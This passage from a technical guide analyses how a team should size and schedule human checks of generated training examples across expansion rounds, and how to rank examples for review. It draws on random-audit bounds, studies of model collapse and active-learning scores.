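Both rates depend on ε and h, which the team knows only roughly, but a random audit requires neither. Suppose reviewers draw n examples at random from a round, check them against intent and find nothing wrong. If more than a tolerated share τ of the round were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be less than (1 − τ)^n, which is less than e^(−τn). Setting e^(−τn) equal to δ gives n = ln(1/δ)/τ. When τ and δ are both 5%, a round with more than 5% of its examples wrong has less than a 5% chance of passing 60 checks.

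In a loop of T rounds, each of the T audits could mislead the team. The chance that at least one of them does so is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. The team can therefore give each round a failure probability of δ/T, and the number of clean checks per round becomes

**ln(T/δ)/τ**

With τ = δ = 5%, this is about 60 checks for one round, 92 for each of five rounds and 152 for each of a hundred. The exact expression (1 − τ)^n gives 59, 90 and 149. The size of the round makes little difference, because the chance of drawing a wrong example depends on the share of wrong examples, not on their number. Round 5, with 24,300 examples, needs 90 checks, and round 1, with 300, needs 74.

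A team that has not decided when to stop can't divide δ by T. It can instead give round t a failure probability of δ/(t(t + 1)), since these probabilities add up to δ over infinitely many rounds. The number of checks then rises from 74 in round 1 to 128 in round 5. Keeping the option to continue modestly increases the total for five rounds, from 460 to about 530.

These guarantees require reviewers to check examples against intent. Reviewers then count inherited errors the same way as new ones, so each round's audit is valid regardless of what happened in earlier rounds.

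A round can meet the tolerance and still fail the audit. If 1% of its examples are wrong, it has a 40% chance of yielding 92 clean checks, and the chance that five such rounds all pass is about 1%. For a 90% chance of passing, the error share must be close to 0.1%. If the team allows one wrong example in the sample, it needs 130 checks per round for the same guarantee, and the chance of passing at a 1% error share rises to 63%. The team must decide separately whether a failed round may still seed the next. In the running example, unchecked rounds start at an error share of 5%, so they would almost never pass, and the team would have to use most of the remaining 740 checks for corrections.

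### Checks against the parent only

Checks against the parent are quicker, but each one covers just one step of an example's history and misses inherited errors.

Such checks can still support a guarantee about the last round. Call a step faulty if the child does not follow properly from its parent, and let a_t be the share of faulty steps in round t. An example in the last round can be wrong only if at least one of the T steps between it and its seed is faulty. All examples in a round have the same number of descendants, so the faulty steps in round t affect exactly a share a_t of the last round. The share of wrong examples in the last round is therefore at most a_1 + a_2 + … + a_T.

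To keep this sum within τ, the team can allow each round a share τ/T of faulty steps. The number of clean checks per round rises to T ln(T/δ)/τ, and the total is

**T² ln(T/δ)/τ**

With checks against the parent, five rounds have an allowance of 1% each and need about 461 checks per round, or 2,303 in all. Ten rounds have an allowance of 0.5% each and need about 10,600 checks in all, whereas a total of only 1,060 checks against intent would provide a guarantee for each of the ten rounds. Checking against the parent takes exactly T times as many checks, where T is the number of rounds. In a five-round loop, it therefore saves time only if each check takes less than a fifth as long as a check against intent, which means less than one minute if a check against intent takes five.

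The 2,303 checks include 461 for round 1, which has only 300 examples. If reviewers check all 300 and correct every faulty step, the other four rounds can share the whole tolerance. Each then needs about 351 checks, which lowers the total to 1,700. When h = 1, tightening the bound would reduce the number of checks only slightly, because if 1% of the steps in each of five rounds are faulty, 4.9% of the last round is wrong. When h is lower, the true share of wrong examples is lower too, but reviewers can't detect this by checking examples against their parents.

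In a loop with no planned end, the allowances must shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite total. An allowance of τ/(t(t + 1)) for round t would work, but the number of checks per round would then grow faster than t².

### Why a check against the truth makes a difference

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, analyse the same kind of accumulation in models that train on their own output. In their simplest example, a program estimates an average from n real measurements, generates n_1 artificial ones around its estimate, makes a new estimate from those, and continues in this way. If the measurements have a variance of 1, the expected squared error of the estimate after T steps is

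1/n + 1/n_1 + 1/n_2 + … + 1/n_(T−1)

Each step adds sampling error, and nothing removes the error from earlier steps. With equal sample sizes, the total error grows in proportion to T. It stays finite only if the sample sizes grow faster than in proportion to t. If the sizes are 2n, 4n, 8n and so on, the total never exceeds 2/n. Xu and colleagues count training samples, not human checks, but their program has the same weakness as a reviewer who checks only against the parent, because each step starts from the previous result and no step refers back to the truth.

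Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, showed that verification against the truth can stop this accumulation. They study linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by giving a weight to each of d features. In every round, the current model generates m responses with random noise of scale σ. A verifier accepts a response only if it lies within a distance w of the correct value, and a new model is then fitted to the accepted responses alone. The expected squared error of the model after T rounds is at most the sum of two terms:

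- the initial error multiplied by (2w⁴/9σ⁴)^T, and
- accumulated sampling error of order dwσ/m, whatever the value of T.

The initial error shrinks by the same factor in each round. If w is half of σ, and that is small enough for the theorem to apply, the factor is 1/72. Each round's sampling error shrinks in the same way in later rounds, so the contributions form a geometric series with a finite sum. The error share behaves similarly, because the recurrence multiplies the previous round's share by (1 − sv)(h − ε). With h = 1 and 49% of errors caught, that factor is also 0.49.

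The theorem assumes that the verifier is an oracle that knows the correct values and tests every response. It also assumes that the features follow a normal distribution and that the batch size, noise and threshold stay the same in all rounds. The threshold must be small compared with the noise, enough responses must pass, and the initial model must not be too far off. A team that checks 3% of its examples is far from meeting these conditions. Sheen and Zhou also prove that, with a loose threshold, removing a fixed proportion of the initial error takes a number of rounds at least proportional to (w/σ)². The analysis shows that a loop can run for many rounds without accumulating error, but it gives no verification rate for a human team.

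It also shows a drawback of rejecting examples. When the noise is small, the responses that pass tend to be for questions the model could already answer well, so training on them improves it little. In a one-round experiment with sentence pairs people had rated for similarity, test error was lowest at an intermediate threshold, although noise in the human ratings may have contributed. Reviewers who correct wrong examples instead of deleting them keep the difficult cases in the set.

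*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses linear regression but drops the oracle assumption. Its verifier compares the data with a reference point that may differ from the truth. Filtering helps at first because it reduces random error. Over many rounds, however, the model converges to the verifier's reference point, and the early gains level off or even reverse unless that point is correct. A stricter filter changes how fast the model converges but not the point it reaches. In a test with handwritten digits, a model that started from 500 real images produced much clearer digits after 40 rounds with a filter, whereas its output deteriorated badly without one.

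The detection rate s in the recurrence assumes that reviewers miss errors at random. If they all read the tobacco example's reason as "leave ethics out", they will approve the hearing example every time, and s is zero for that fault. Checking more examples then won't catch it, so the formula for a constant rate is falsely reassuring.

### One audit of the finished set

A team could also skip the audits between rounds and check the finished set once. If 60 randomly chosen examples all match the intent, that is enough to guarantee that at most 5% of the 36,300 examples are wrong. The team does not have to split δ, because it makes only one claim, or τ, because checking against intent counts errors from every round. Auditing the five rounds separately takes almost eight times as many checks because it supports a claim about each round.

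A single audit of the finished set reveals little about the early rounds. Two thirds of the set comes from round 5 and less than 1% from round 1, so a sample of 60 contains half an example from round 1 on average. This is a problem for a team that wants to use the early rounds separately, perhaps as seeds for another project.

An audit is also much more likely to fail if nobody has checked the set along the way. Without those checks, about 21% of the finished set in the running example is wrong if h = 1, and about 9% if h = 0.5. The chance that 60 audit checks find no errors is roughly one in a million in the first case and 0.4% in the second.

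Errors found only after the last round take more work to fix. A reviewer could have fixed a round 1 error with one correction before round 2, but by the end, if h = 1, that error has 120 wrong descendants across four rounds. Reviewers' notes also come too late to improve the generator's guidance, and a dozen errors in a sample of 60, nearly all from the last two rounds, would not show where they began. The team would have to review the whole set, which takes 3,025 hours, or discard and regenerate several rounds.

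A final audit takes only five hours and is worth doing even if reviewers have made corrections throughout. It leaves 1,140 of the 1,200 checks for use during the loop, when a correction can still prevent later errors.

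## Dividing a fixed number of checks between early and late rounds

Correcting an error in round 1 can prevent up to 120 later ones, while correcting an error in round 5 fixes only that example. But errors are more common in round 5, and a team that skips the later rounds will miss any new kind of mistake there. If wrong examples usually produce wrong children, a team with 1,200 checks should use most of them in the first two rounds and keep a few hundred for the rest. If children are usually correct even when their parent is wrong, the split matters much less, and later checks can even be more useful.

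### What a check is worth in each round

Suppose a reviewer checks one example in round t and nobody checks its descendants. The example is wrong with probability p_t, the round's error share before checking. A wrong example has kh wrong children on average, (kh)² wrong grandchildren, and so on until round T. A reviewer who recognises the error, which happens with probability s, corrects the example before it can pass the mistake on. The expected value of the check, counted in wrong examples, is therefore

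**s · p_t · (1 + kh + (kh)² + … + (kh)^(T−t))**

This slightly overstates the benefit, because a corrected example also has some wrong children. Each of its children is wrong with probability ε instead of h, so the correction lowers the risk by only h − ε. Replacing kh with k(h − ε) gives the net value. In the running example with h = s = 1 and no other checks, that means multiplying by 2.85 per round instead of 3:

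| Round | Chance that an example is wrong | A wrong example plus its wrong descendants | Value of a check | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 121 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 40 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 14.3% | 13 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 18.5% | 4 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Checking all 300 examples in round 1 leaves the finished set with 1,516 fewer wrong examples, while 300 checks in round 5 would remove 68. A check in round 1 therefore reduces the final number of wrong examples by about 22 times as much, even though a reviewer in round 5 finds errors more than four times as often.

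The value of a check also depends on the other checks. Once reviewers have corrected round 1, only 5% of the examples in round 2 are wrong, and the net value of a check there falls from 3.4 to 1.8. A check in round 3 would then be worth only 1.2, so the next 900 checks should go to round 2, which uses up the rest of the budget.

### Five ways to divide 1,200 checks

The recurrence from the pilot section gives the error share of each round under any plan. With h = s = 1 and ε = 5%, it becomes

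e_t = (1 − v_t)(0.05 + 0.95e_(t−1))

where v_t is the verification rate in round t. Consider a mixed plan that checks round 1 in full and 225 examples in each later round:

- In round 1, v_1 = 1, so no errors remain.
- In round 2, v_2 = 225/900 = 25%. The error share is 0.75 × 5% = 3.75%, or 34 wrong examples.
- In round 3, v_3 = 225/2,700 = 8.3%. Before checking, 5% + 0.95 × 3.75% = 8.56% of the round is wrong. Checking lowers this to 7.8%, or 212 examples.
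- In round 4, v_4 = 2.8%, and checking lowers the error share from 12.5% to 12.1%, or 981 examples.
- In round 5, v_5 = 0.9%, and checking lowers it from 16.5% to 16.4%, or 3,974 examples.

The total is 5,200 wrong examples, or 14.3% of 36,300. The same steps for four other plans give:

| Plan | e_1 | e_2 | e_3 | e_4 | e_5 | Wrong examples | Share of the whole set | Share if h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
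| No checks | 5.0% | 9.8% | 14.3% | 18.5% | 22.6% | 7,487 | 20.6% | 8.8% |
| All 1,200 in round 5 | 5.0% | 9.8% | 14.3% | 18.5% | 21.5% | 7,216 | 19.9% | 8.5% |
| Same rate in every round (3.3%) | 4.8% | 9.3% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 6,836 | 18.8% | 8.3% |
| Front-loaded: rounds 1 and 2 in full | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 9.8% | 14.3% | 4,391 | 12.1% | 7.5% |
| Mixed: round 1 in full, 225 in each later round | 0% | 3.8% | 7.8% | 12.1% | 16.4% | 5,200 | 14.3% | 7.8% |

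The front-loaded plan removes or prevents more than eleven times as many errors as saving all the checks for round 5. In effect, it turns a five-round loop that starts from 100 verified seeds into a three-round loop that starts from 900. If reviewers catch only four in five of the wrong examples they see, the plan's result worsens from 12.1% to 13.1%.

Even the front-loaded plan leaves two of the five rounds well above a tolerance of 5%. A team that must stay within 5% could stop after round 3, when 135 of 3,900 examples (3.5%) are wrong. If it needs all 36,300 examples, dividing the 1,200 checks differently will not keep errors within 5%.

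With h = 0.5, all five plans end within 1.3 percentage points of one another. A team whose pilot suggests a low inheritance rate would therefore lose little by spreading its checks across rounds.

The front-loaded plan also leaves 35,100 examples, 97% of the set, unread. The mixed plan does about two points worse when h = 1, but it lets the team see what is happening in the later rounds. If the fresh error rate tripled to 15% in round 4, reviewers who drew their 225 examples at random would find about 49 wrong ones instead of the expected 28, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The team would miss this change under the front-loaded plan.

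The team can get most of this information with fewer wrong examples. It could check round 1 in full, 630 examples in round 2 and 90 in each of rounds 3 to 5, again 1,200 checks in total. The share of wrong examples would be 13.1%, about one point above the front-loaded plan. Samples of 90 are less precise, but they would usually still reveal a tripling of the fresh error rate.

Later checks can also make up for the early checks they replace if the team acts on the results. In the mixed plan, reviewers' notes from rounds 2 and 3 could improve the generator's guidance for rounds 4 and 5. If this lowered the fresh error rate in those rounds by about a third, from 5% to 3.4%, the mixed plan would end with about as few errors as the front-loaded plan. But reviewers also write notes on 1,200 early examples in the front-loaded plan, so later checks have this advantage only if they reveal mistakes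 that do not occur in the early rounds.

### When later checks are worth more

Later rounds may well contain new kinds of mistakes, because the obvious cases have run out. Valid new examples are also scarcer by then, and Avestimehr and colleagues calculated that this scarcity calls for stricter verification. If the team retrains or replaces the generator halfway through, the early checks measure the old generator's error rate.

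Whether these changes justify moving checks to later rounds depends on how fast an error multiplies. Provided that the later rounds are otherwise unchecked, a check in one round is worth more than a check in the next whenever k(h − ε) is at least as large as the factor by which the error share before checking rises between them. In the running example with h = 1, k(h − ε) is 2.85, while the error share at most doubles from one round to the next. Early checks therefore win easily. With low inheritance and a rising fresh error rate, the order can change:

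| Round | h = 1, ε = 5% | h = 0.5, ε = 5% | h = 0.2, ε rising from 5% to 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 0.48 | 0.106 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.34 | 0.116 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.100 |

*Net value of one check, in wrong examples, if there are no other checks.*

In the last column, checks are most valuable in round 4, but even there each check reduces the number of wrong examples by only 0.119, so a team would need more than eight checks to remove one error. Where late checks are best for correcting errors, the whole budget achieves little, and improving the generator may be a better use of the time.

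A small fan-out has a similar effect, because each error then has fewer children. Time per check also matters. If a subtle case in round 5 takes ten minutes to judge instead of five, reviewers can check only half as many per hour. They may also catch fewer of the errors in subtle cases, which lowers s.

*SAM 3* (2025) describes how Meta combined early human checks with some later ones when collecting training data for a model that outlines every object matching a phrase. In the first phase, people verified the proposed outlines, and the project collected 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. The team then used the human verdicts to train automatic verifiers, which took over most of the work while people concentrated on the hardest cases. When the project later expanded to new kinds of image, one automatic verifier worked well without further training, but the other, which judged whether the outlines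 covered every matching object, needed a modest amount of new human supervision. A change of subject matter can therefore be a reason to bring people back in a late round. The automatic verifiers roughly doubled annotation speed compared with people working alone, but that comparison does not show whether human effort is more useful early or late.

Research on factory inspection also supports checking every round. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) analyses where to place inspections in a multi-stage process so that a fault can be traced to the stage that caused it. If every stage obscures the evidence equally, even spacing is best, because the longest stretch without an inspection determines how much data is needed in the worst case. The front-loaded plan leaves three rounds in a row unchecked, so if a final audit found many errors, the team would struggle to tell whether they began in round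 3, 4 or 5. But the analysis is about locating faults, and a few checks per round may be enough for that.

### Why a training budget should grow and a checking budget need not

In *Spend Wisely*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Yang and colleagues study how to divide a fixed budget for generation and training between iterations when an automatic verifier does all the filtering. Besides the theorem on constant batches described earlier, they show that a loop should keep exponentially more data in each iteration. This might seem to recommend the opposite of front-loading, but their budget doesn't include human checks.

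Their simplest case shows where the exponential growth comes from. The generator draws numbers from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance σ², and the ideal mean is zero. The verifier keeps a number x with probability exp(−x²/2κ²), which favours numbers near zero, and the average of the numbers kept becomes the new mean. Let q = 1 + σ²/κ². Each iteration then divides the mean by q on average, but it also adds random error, which is smaller when the batch is larger. Later iterations shrink that error as well, so by the end of T iterations, numbered from 0, the batch of n_t numbers in iteration t has contributed

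σ² / (n_t q^(2(T−t)−1))

to the variance of the final mean. An early batch contributes little because the later filtering has had time to reduce its error. With a fixed total number of retained samples, the final variance is smallest when n_t is proportional to q^t. If σ = κ, for instance, q is 2 and each batch should be twice as large as the one before.

Under more general assumptions, Yang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a suitable exponential schedule costs no more than a polynomial one. They then tested the idea on school mathematics with Llama-3-8B, an open language model. In each iteration, the model wrote solutions and trained on those with the correct final answer. The table shows its accuracy on three sets of problems, with the best of three tested sizes for the constant and linear schedules:

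| Schedule | Basic problems | One extra clause | Two extra clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 55.6% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Constant | 64.0% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Linear growth | 64.2% | 40.8% | 19.2% |
| Doubling each iteration | 65.7% | 47.3% | 20.7% |

Doubling did best on all three sets, with a clear lead on one. In a second experiment, on removing noise from images, exponential growth was slightly better than linear growth at one noise level and slightly worse at the other. Yang and colleagues tuned the exponential schedule, which may have given it a small advantage.

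A team can't tell from this when to use human checks. The cost formula in *Spend Wisely* includes each generated sample and each sample used in training, but not verification, because the verifier is automatic and examines everything. Also, an early mistake shrinks by a factor of q in every later iteration in the simple case, whereas it is multiplied by kh in example expansion with few checks. Where effort is most useful depends on whether early errors grow or shrink, so the same kind of reasoning leads to opposite answers in the two cases.

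The running example already follows the advice on data, since its rounds triple in size. If the team also tripled its checks each round, it would make about 10, 30, 89, 268 and 803 checks. This is the plan that checks at the same rate in every round, and it leaves 18.8% of the set wrong. The front-loaded plan generates the same number of examples in each round but leaves 12.1% wrong.

### Human-written examples instead of checks

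People can also use their hours to write new examples. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) gradually replaced the human-written items in eight datasets for checking facts or answering questions against a given text with items from GPT-3.5, keeping the total fixed. On almost all the datasets, models trained on the mixed data lost little accuracy until 90% of the items were machine-written. Replacing the last 10% caused a much larger drop. In training sets of 5,000 items, including 125 human-written ones (2.5%) reliably gave better results than including none.

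Ashok and May also estimated how many extra machine-written items would match the benefit of 200 human-written ones. For WANLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one follows from the other, the average was about 17,700, so a human-written item is the better buy there if it costs less than about 88 machine-written ones. The estimate ranged across datasets from a median of 237 for FEVER, a set of factual claims, to 36,901 for FairytaleQA, a set of questions about stories. The largest figures come from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data, and Ashok and May advise against taking them literally.

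These results don't show that people need to check only 2.5% or 10% of a generated set. A human-written item can add a case or phrasing that the generator would not have produced. In this experiment, the machine-written items copied more wording from the source texts than the human-written ones did. A check adds nothing new unless the example is wrong, and at an error rate of 5%, 95 of every 100 checks leave the set unchanged. The machine-written items also came from a single pass and weren't used to generate more, so the experiment can't show whether human effort is more useful early or late.

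It does suggest that a team should consider using some of its hours to write more seeds. If writing and verifying a seed takes 25 minutes, the time that the mixed plan assigns to 225 checks in round 5 would be enough for 45 new seeds. These could be most useful late in the loop, when the generator is producing fewer new ideas. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) compares uses of a fixed training budget in physics and mathematics, and finds that adding a new real question is better than adding another response to an existing one. With equal numbers of training examples, extra responses to the original questions were better than questions synthesised from them. The paper limits this second finding to a fixed budget and to questions generated directly from the existing seeds, but example expansion produces its examples in much the same way.

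Human data is not always worth its price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared datasets of equal cost instead of equal size. They trained three open models on preferences, which are judgements about which of two responses is better. They priced a human judgement at $1.30, while a machine-made pair with its judgement cost one or two cents. For training a helpful assistant, synthetic data did at least as well as every human source at every shared budget from $100 to $1,000. Human data overtook it only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. Splitting that budget between the two kinds of data was nearly always worse than using the better one alone.

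The two results are compatible, because Banerjee and colleagues' $100 bought only 76 human judgements, from which a model can learn little, whereas Ashok and May added their human items to thousands of synthetic ones. A human judgement is more like a check than a written example is, but Banerjee and colleagues trained directly on the judgements. In an expansion loop, a check can also prevent errors in dozens of later examples, a benefit neither experiment measured.

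### Experiments that divide human feedback over time

A search of arXiv, the main repository for machine learning papers, found no experiment that compares the errors remaining after different divisions of a fixed number of human checks between rounds of example expansion. The case for early checks therefore rests on the recurrence and the pilot's estimates of ε and h. A few experiments on related problems vary when a model receives feedback.

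The closest is by a different group from the one behind *Spend Wisely*. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, trained a language model in three iterations. In each one, the model wrote responses, an annotator judged selected pairs of them, and the model trained on the judgements. The total of 30,000 instructions was the same for all three schedules:

| Schedule | Instructions per iteration | Win rate, judged by the annotator model | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 |
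|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| Constant | 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| Decreasing | 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to a reference response from GPT-4. Both judges ranked the increasing schedule last but disagreed on which of the other two was better. The paper recommends the decreasing schedule on the grounds that the quality of later data depends on the model trained in earlier iterations. That reasoning resembles the argument for early checks, but the differences in win rate are small and the paper reports no margins of error for them. The experiment also used a reward model in place of human annotators, and used its judgements to train the model instead of to remove errors from a pool of examples.

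An earlier test found even less difference. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots using a program that stood in for a human teacher and chose the better of two movements. With the same total number of questions, one schedule started with twice as many as a uniform schedule and then decreased, while another started with half as many and then increased. Over ten runs per task, neither did much better than the uniform schedule in most tasks. The robots produced new movements throughout training, so a mistaken movement was not used to generate thousands of others, as a wrong example can be in example expansion.

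Developers have tried different schedules, and the question remains unsettled. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a training method that asks for human feedback often at first and less often later. *Quantity vs Quality* (2022) instead increased the number of validations per label as a classifier trained, from one in the first tenth of training to three in the second, five in the third, and seven for the rest. The idea was that a classifier can learn roughly from many unreliable labels before it needs fewer, better ones. That may suit a classifier, but in an expansion loop the unreliable early examples would already have been used to generate others.

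*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has the most heavily front-loaded design. The project collected 40 million preference pairs for training reward models. People took part in eight iterations, which accumulated about one million pairs, most of them labelled by language models that consulted similar human-labelled cases. In each iteration, the project searched for new pairs like those the current reward model had judged wrongly. Language models and the trained reward models then processed tens of millions of pairs with no further human labelling. The resulting models scored well on seven benchmarks, so a loop can succeed when people stop labelling early. But the later pairs came from existing public collections and were not derived from the early ones, and the project did not test whether some late human labels would have improved the result.

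A team could run the missing experiment by expanding the same seeds under two plans and auditing random samples of both finished sets. If h = 1, the team would need about 450 audit checks per set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the front-loaded plan's 12.1% and the equal-rate plan's 18.8% at the 5% significance level. Detecting the difference between the front-loaded plan and the mixed plan's 14.3% would take more than 3,000 checks per set. Errors that cluster in families would raise both numbers. The first comparison is practical, but the second would take several times as many checks as the team has to divide between rounds.

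## Choosing which examples to check within a round

Under the mixed plan, reviewers check 225 of the 900 examples in round 2. About 45 of the 900 are wrong, and reviewers who pick at random will find about 11 of them. They could find more in the same time by ranking the examples by how likely they are to be wrong and checking from the top. For instance, if the top quarter of the ranking contained 27 of the 45, the error share after checking would be 2.0% instead of 3.8%.

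Replacing v in the recurrence with c, the share of the round's wrong examples that reviewers check, accounts for this. With random checks, c equals v on average. Here c is 60%, or 2.4 times v. If the ranking kept that advantage in rounds 3 to 5, the mixed plan would leave 11.8% of the whole set wrong instead of 14.3% (with h = s = 1), slightly less than the front-loaded plan's 12.1%. A ranking can't improve the front-loaded plan because its reviewers read rounds 1 and 2 in full and nothing afterwards.

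How well a real ranking works depends on which errors the scorer can recognise. If the score comes from a model with the same misconceptions as the generator, some errors will rank near the bottom every time. Targeted checks never reach those errors, so a team should keep some of its checks random.

### Risk and reach

A simple priority score for an example is its chance of being wrong multiplied by the number of wrong examples that correcting it would remove or prevent. The previous section used the same calculation for whole rounds.

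Suppose an example in round 3 has a 10% chance of being wrong and will have 12 descendants by the end of round 5. Another example has a 40% chance of being wrong, but the team does not plan to use it as a parent. With an inheritance rate of h = 1, correcting an error in the future parent removes or prevents about 12 wrong examples, so its priority is 0.10 × 12 = 1.2, compared with 0.40 for the riskier example. With h = 0.5, the priorities are nearly equal (0.42 and 0.40), and at lower inheritance rates the riskier example has the higher priority.

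In the running example, all the examples in a round have the same number of descendants, so the order in which to check them depends on risk alone. But if a script draws parents at random from the pool, some examples will have many descendants and others none. In that case, the script should draw the next round's parents before the review, so that reviewers can concentrate on them.

A team can also keep a doubtful example out of the prompts until someone has checked it. This takes no reviewer time, but if the team holds back every doubtful example, the next round will grow only from easy ones. An example with a 95% chance of being wrong hardly needs checking, since the generator can quickly write a replacement.

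### Uncertainty scores

Choosing which unread examples to check is an old problem in *active learning*, a branch of machine learning in which a program selects items for people to label. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, introduced uncertainty sampling. A rough classifier, trained on a few labelled texts, estimates the probability that each unlabelled text belongs to a category. People label the texts with probabilities closest to 0.5, the classifier trains again with the new labels, and the cycle repeats.

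Lewis and Gale tested uncertainty sampling on 319,463 newswire headlines and ten rare categories, such as stories about bonds. Each run started from three examples and added four labels at a time. For a given level of accuracy, uncertainty sampling needed up to 500 times fewer labels than random sampling. But the categories made up only 0.07% to 0.5% of the headlines, so a random sample of several hundred might contain no members. If 5% of a round is wrong, 225 random checks find about 11 errors, so uncertainty sampling has much less room to improve on random checking.

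Later work uses several measures of uncertainty. Suppose an automatic judge, a language model instructed to grade examples, estimates the probability that a response is correct, that it moralizes, and that it evades the request. *Least confidence* is one minus the highest of these probabilities. The *margin* is the difference between the highest and the second highest, so a small margin means high uncertainty. *Entropy* is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the possible verdicts, and is highest when they are equally likely.

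| Example | Correct | Moralizes | Evades | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.54 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

A is the most uncertain example by margin, while B is the most uncertain by the other two measures. All three measures give the same order when only two verdicts are possible. C and D have almost identical uncertainty scores, although C is probably right and D is almost certainly wrong. Uncertainty is useful for choosing which examples to label when training a judge, because the judge learns more from a verdict on A or B than from one on D. To remove errors, a team should rank examples by the last column. Lewis and Gale tested a similar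 rule, relevance sampling, which selects the texts most likely to belong to the category. The two rankings mostly agree when errors are rare, since few examples have a chance of error above 0.5.

### Scores for free text

A team can get the probabilities in the table from the judge. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a script can prompt the judge for a one-word verdict and read off the probabilities of "correct" and "wrong". If the model's provider does not reveal these, the script can repeat the prompt twenty times and count the verdicts.

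Other scores come from the text of the response. A common one is the *loss*, the average of −ln p over the tokens (words or parts of words), where p is the probability the model gave each token. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the loss is 0.28. If the third probability is 0.05 instead, the loss rises to 0.86. Averaging keeps a long response from seeming uncertain just because it is long. A related score computes the entropy of the model's probabilities for all possible tokens at each position, then averages it across positions. A script can also generate several responses to the same request and measure how much they differ.

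These scores partly measure uncertainty about wording. A model may refuse a request every time but begin the refusal in a dozen different ways, and a fluent response that ignores the question can have a very low loss. For examples of behaviour, it is better to compare what several responses do, for instance whether they all provide the requested budget.

Experimental results differ on which scores work best. Tsvigun, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *ATGen*, a software framework for active learning with generated text, note that least confidence, entropy and one well-known diversity rule had not beaten random selection in earlier studies of text generation, and had sometimes done worse. In their own tests on four tasks, three newer methods consistently beat random selection. One of these, HUDS, groups texts with similar loss and combines each text's loss with its distance from the centre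 of its group. On trivia questions, the best methods needed labels for 4% of the data to match what random selection achieved with more than 12%.

Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, found nearly the opposite. In their experiments, a small student model trained on examples from a larger teacher model, and the student's scores determined which examples the teacher used as patterns for the next 1,000. Across four sets of mathematics and logic problems, the best method overall was to choose the patterns on which the student's own answers had the highest loss. Random choice needed 33% to 100% more data to match the best method on each set. Two methods that selected for diversity did little better than random choice. Scores from a large language model acting as judge helped somewhat, but were much more expensive. A separate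 reward model did worse than random choice on an arithmetic puzzle because it gave longer responses higher scores.

The two studies differ in their tasks and in what they select. Both measure model performance after training, not how many wrong examples reviewers would have found, so a team should test a score on its own data. Round 1 suits this test because reviewers have read all of it. If nine of its 15 wrong examples are in the top quarter of the ranking, the estimate of c is 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 80%. Random order would give 25%, so the score is probably useful, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The children of planted faults from the pilot can add wrong examples to the test, although they may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

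### Disagreement and near-duplicates

A single model can give a high probability to a wrong verdict, and Lewis and Gale warned that relying on one classifier underestimates uncertainty. They describe an alternative called query by committee, which in its original form draws two classifiers at random from all those that fit the existing labels and sends a person only the items on which they disagree. Under ideal conditions, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of items examined, while the error falls almost as fast as if people had labelled everything.

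Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* illustrates why the saving can be so large. Suppose items lie on a line and everything above an unknown threshold belongs to one class. Locating the threshold to within a millionth of the items takes about a million labels on randomly chosen items. But labeling the item in the middle of the range still in doubt halves that range each time, so 20 labels are enough.

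This requires a rule that separates the classes perfectly. If even the best available rule misclassifies a share ν of the items, the saving can shrink until active learning needs about ν times as many labels as random sampling to reach high accuracy, ignoring constants. With ν = 10%, that is about a tenth as many labels. Examples of behaviour include many borderline cases, so a team should expect savings closer to this than to the million-to-20 case.

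For free text, the committee can be several judge models, or one model with several sets of instructions. The score is the entropy of their votes. With five judges, a three-to-two split scores 0.97 bits, a four-to-one split scores 0.72, and a unanimous vote scores zero. The members need to differ enough to make different mistakes, which five copies of one model usually won't.

Whichever score is used to rank examples, the top of the list may be full of near-duplicates. If the generator has misunderstood one seed, dozens of examples descended from it could have similar scores, and reviewers would read the same mistake repeatedly. As a simple precaution, Lewis and Gale took half of each batch from just above a probability of 0.5 and half from just below, so that in most cases no more than half of the batch could be exact copies.

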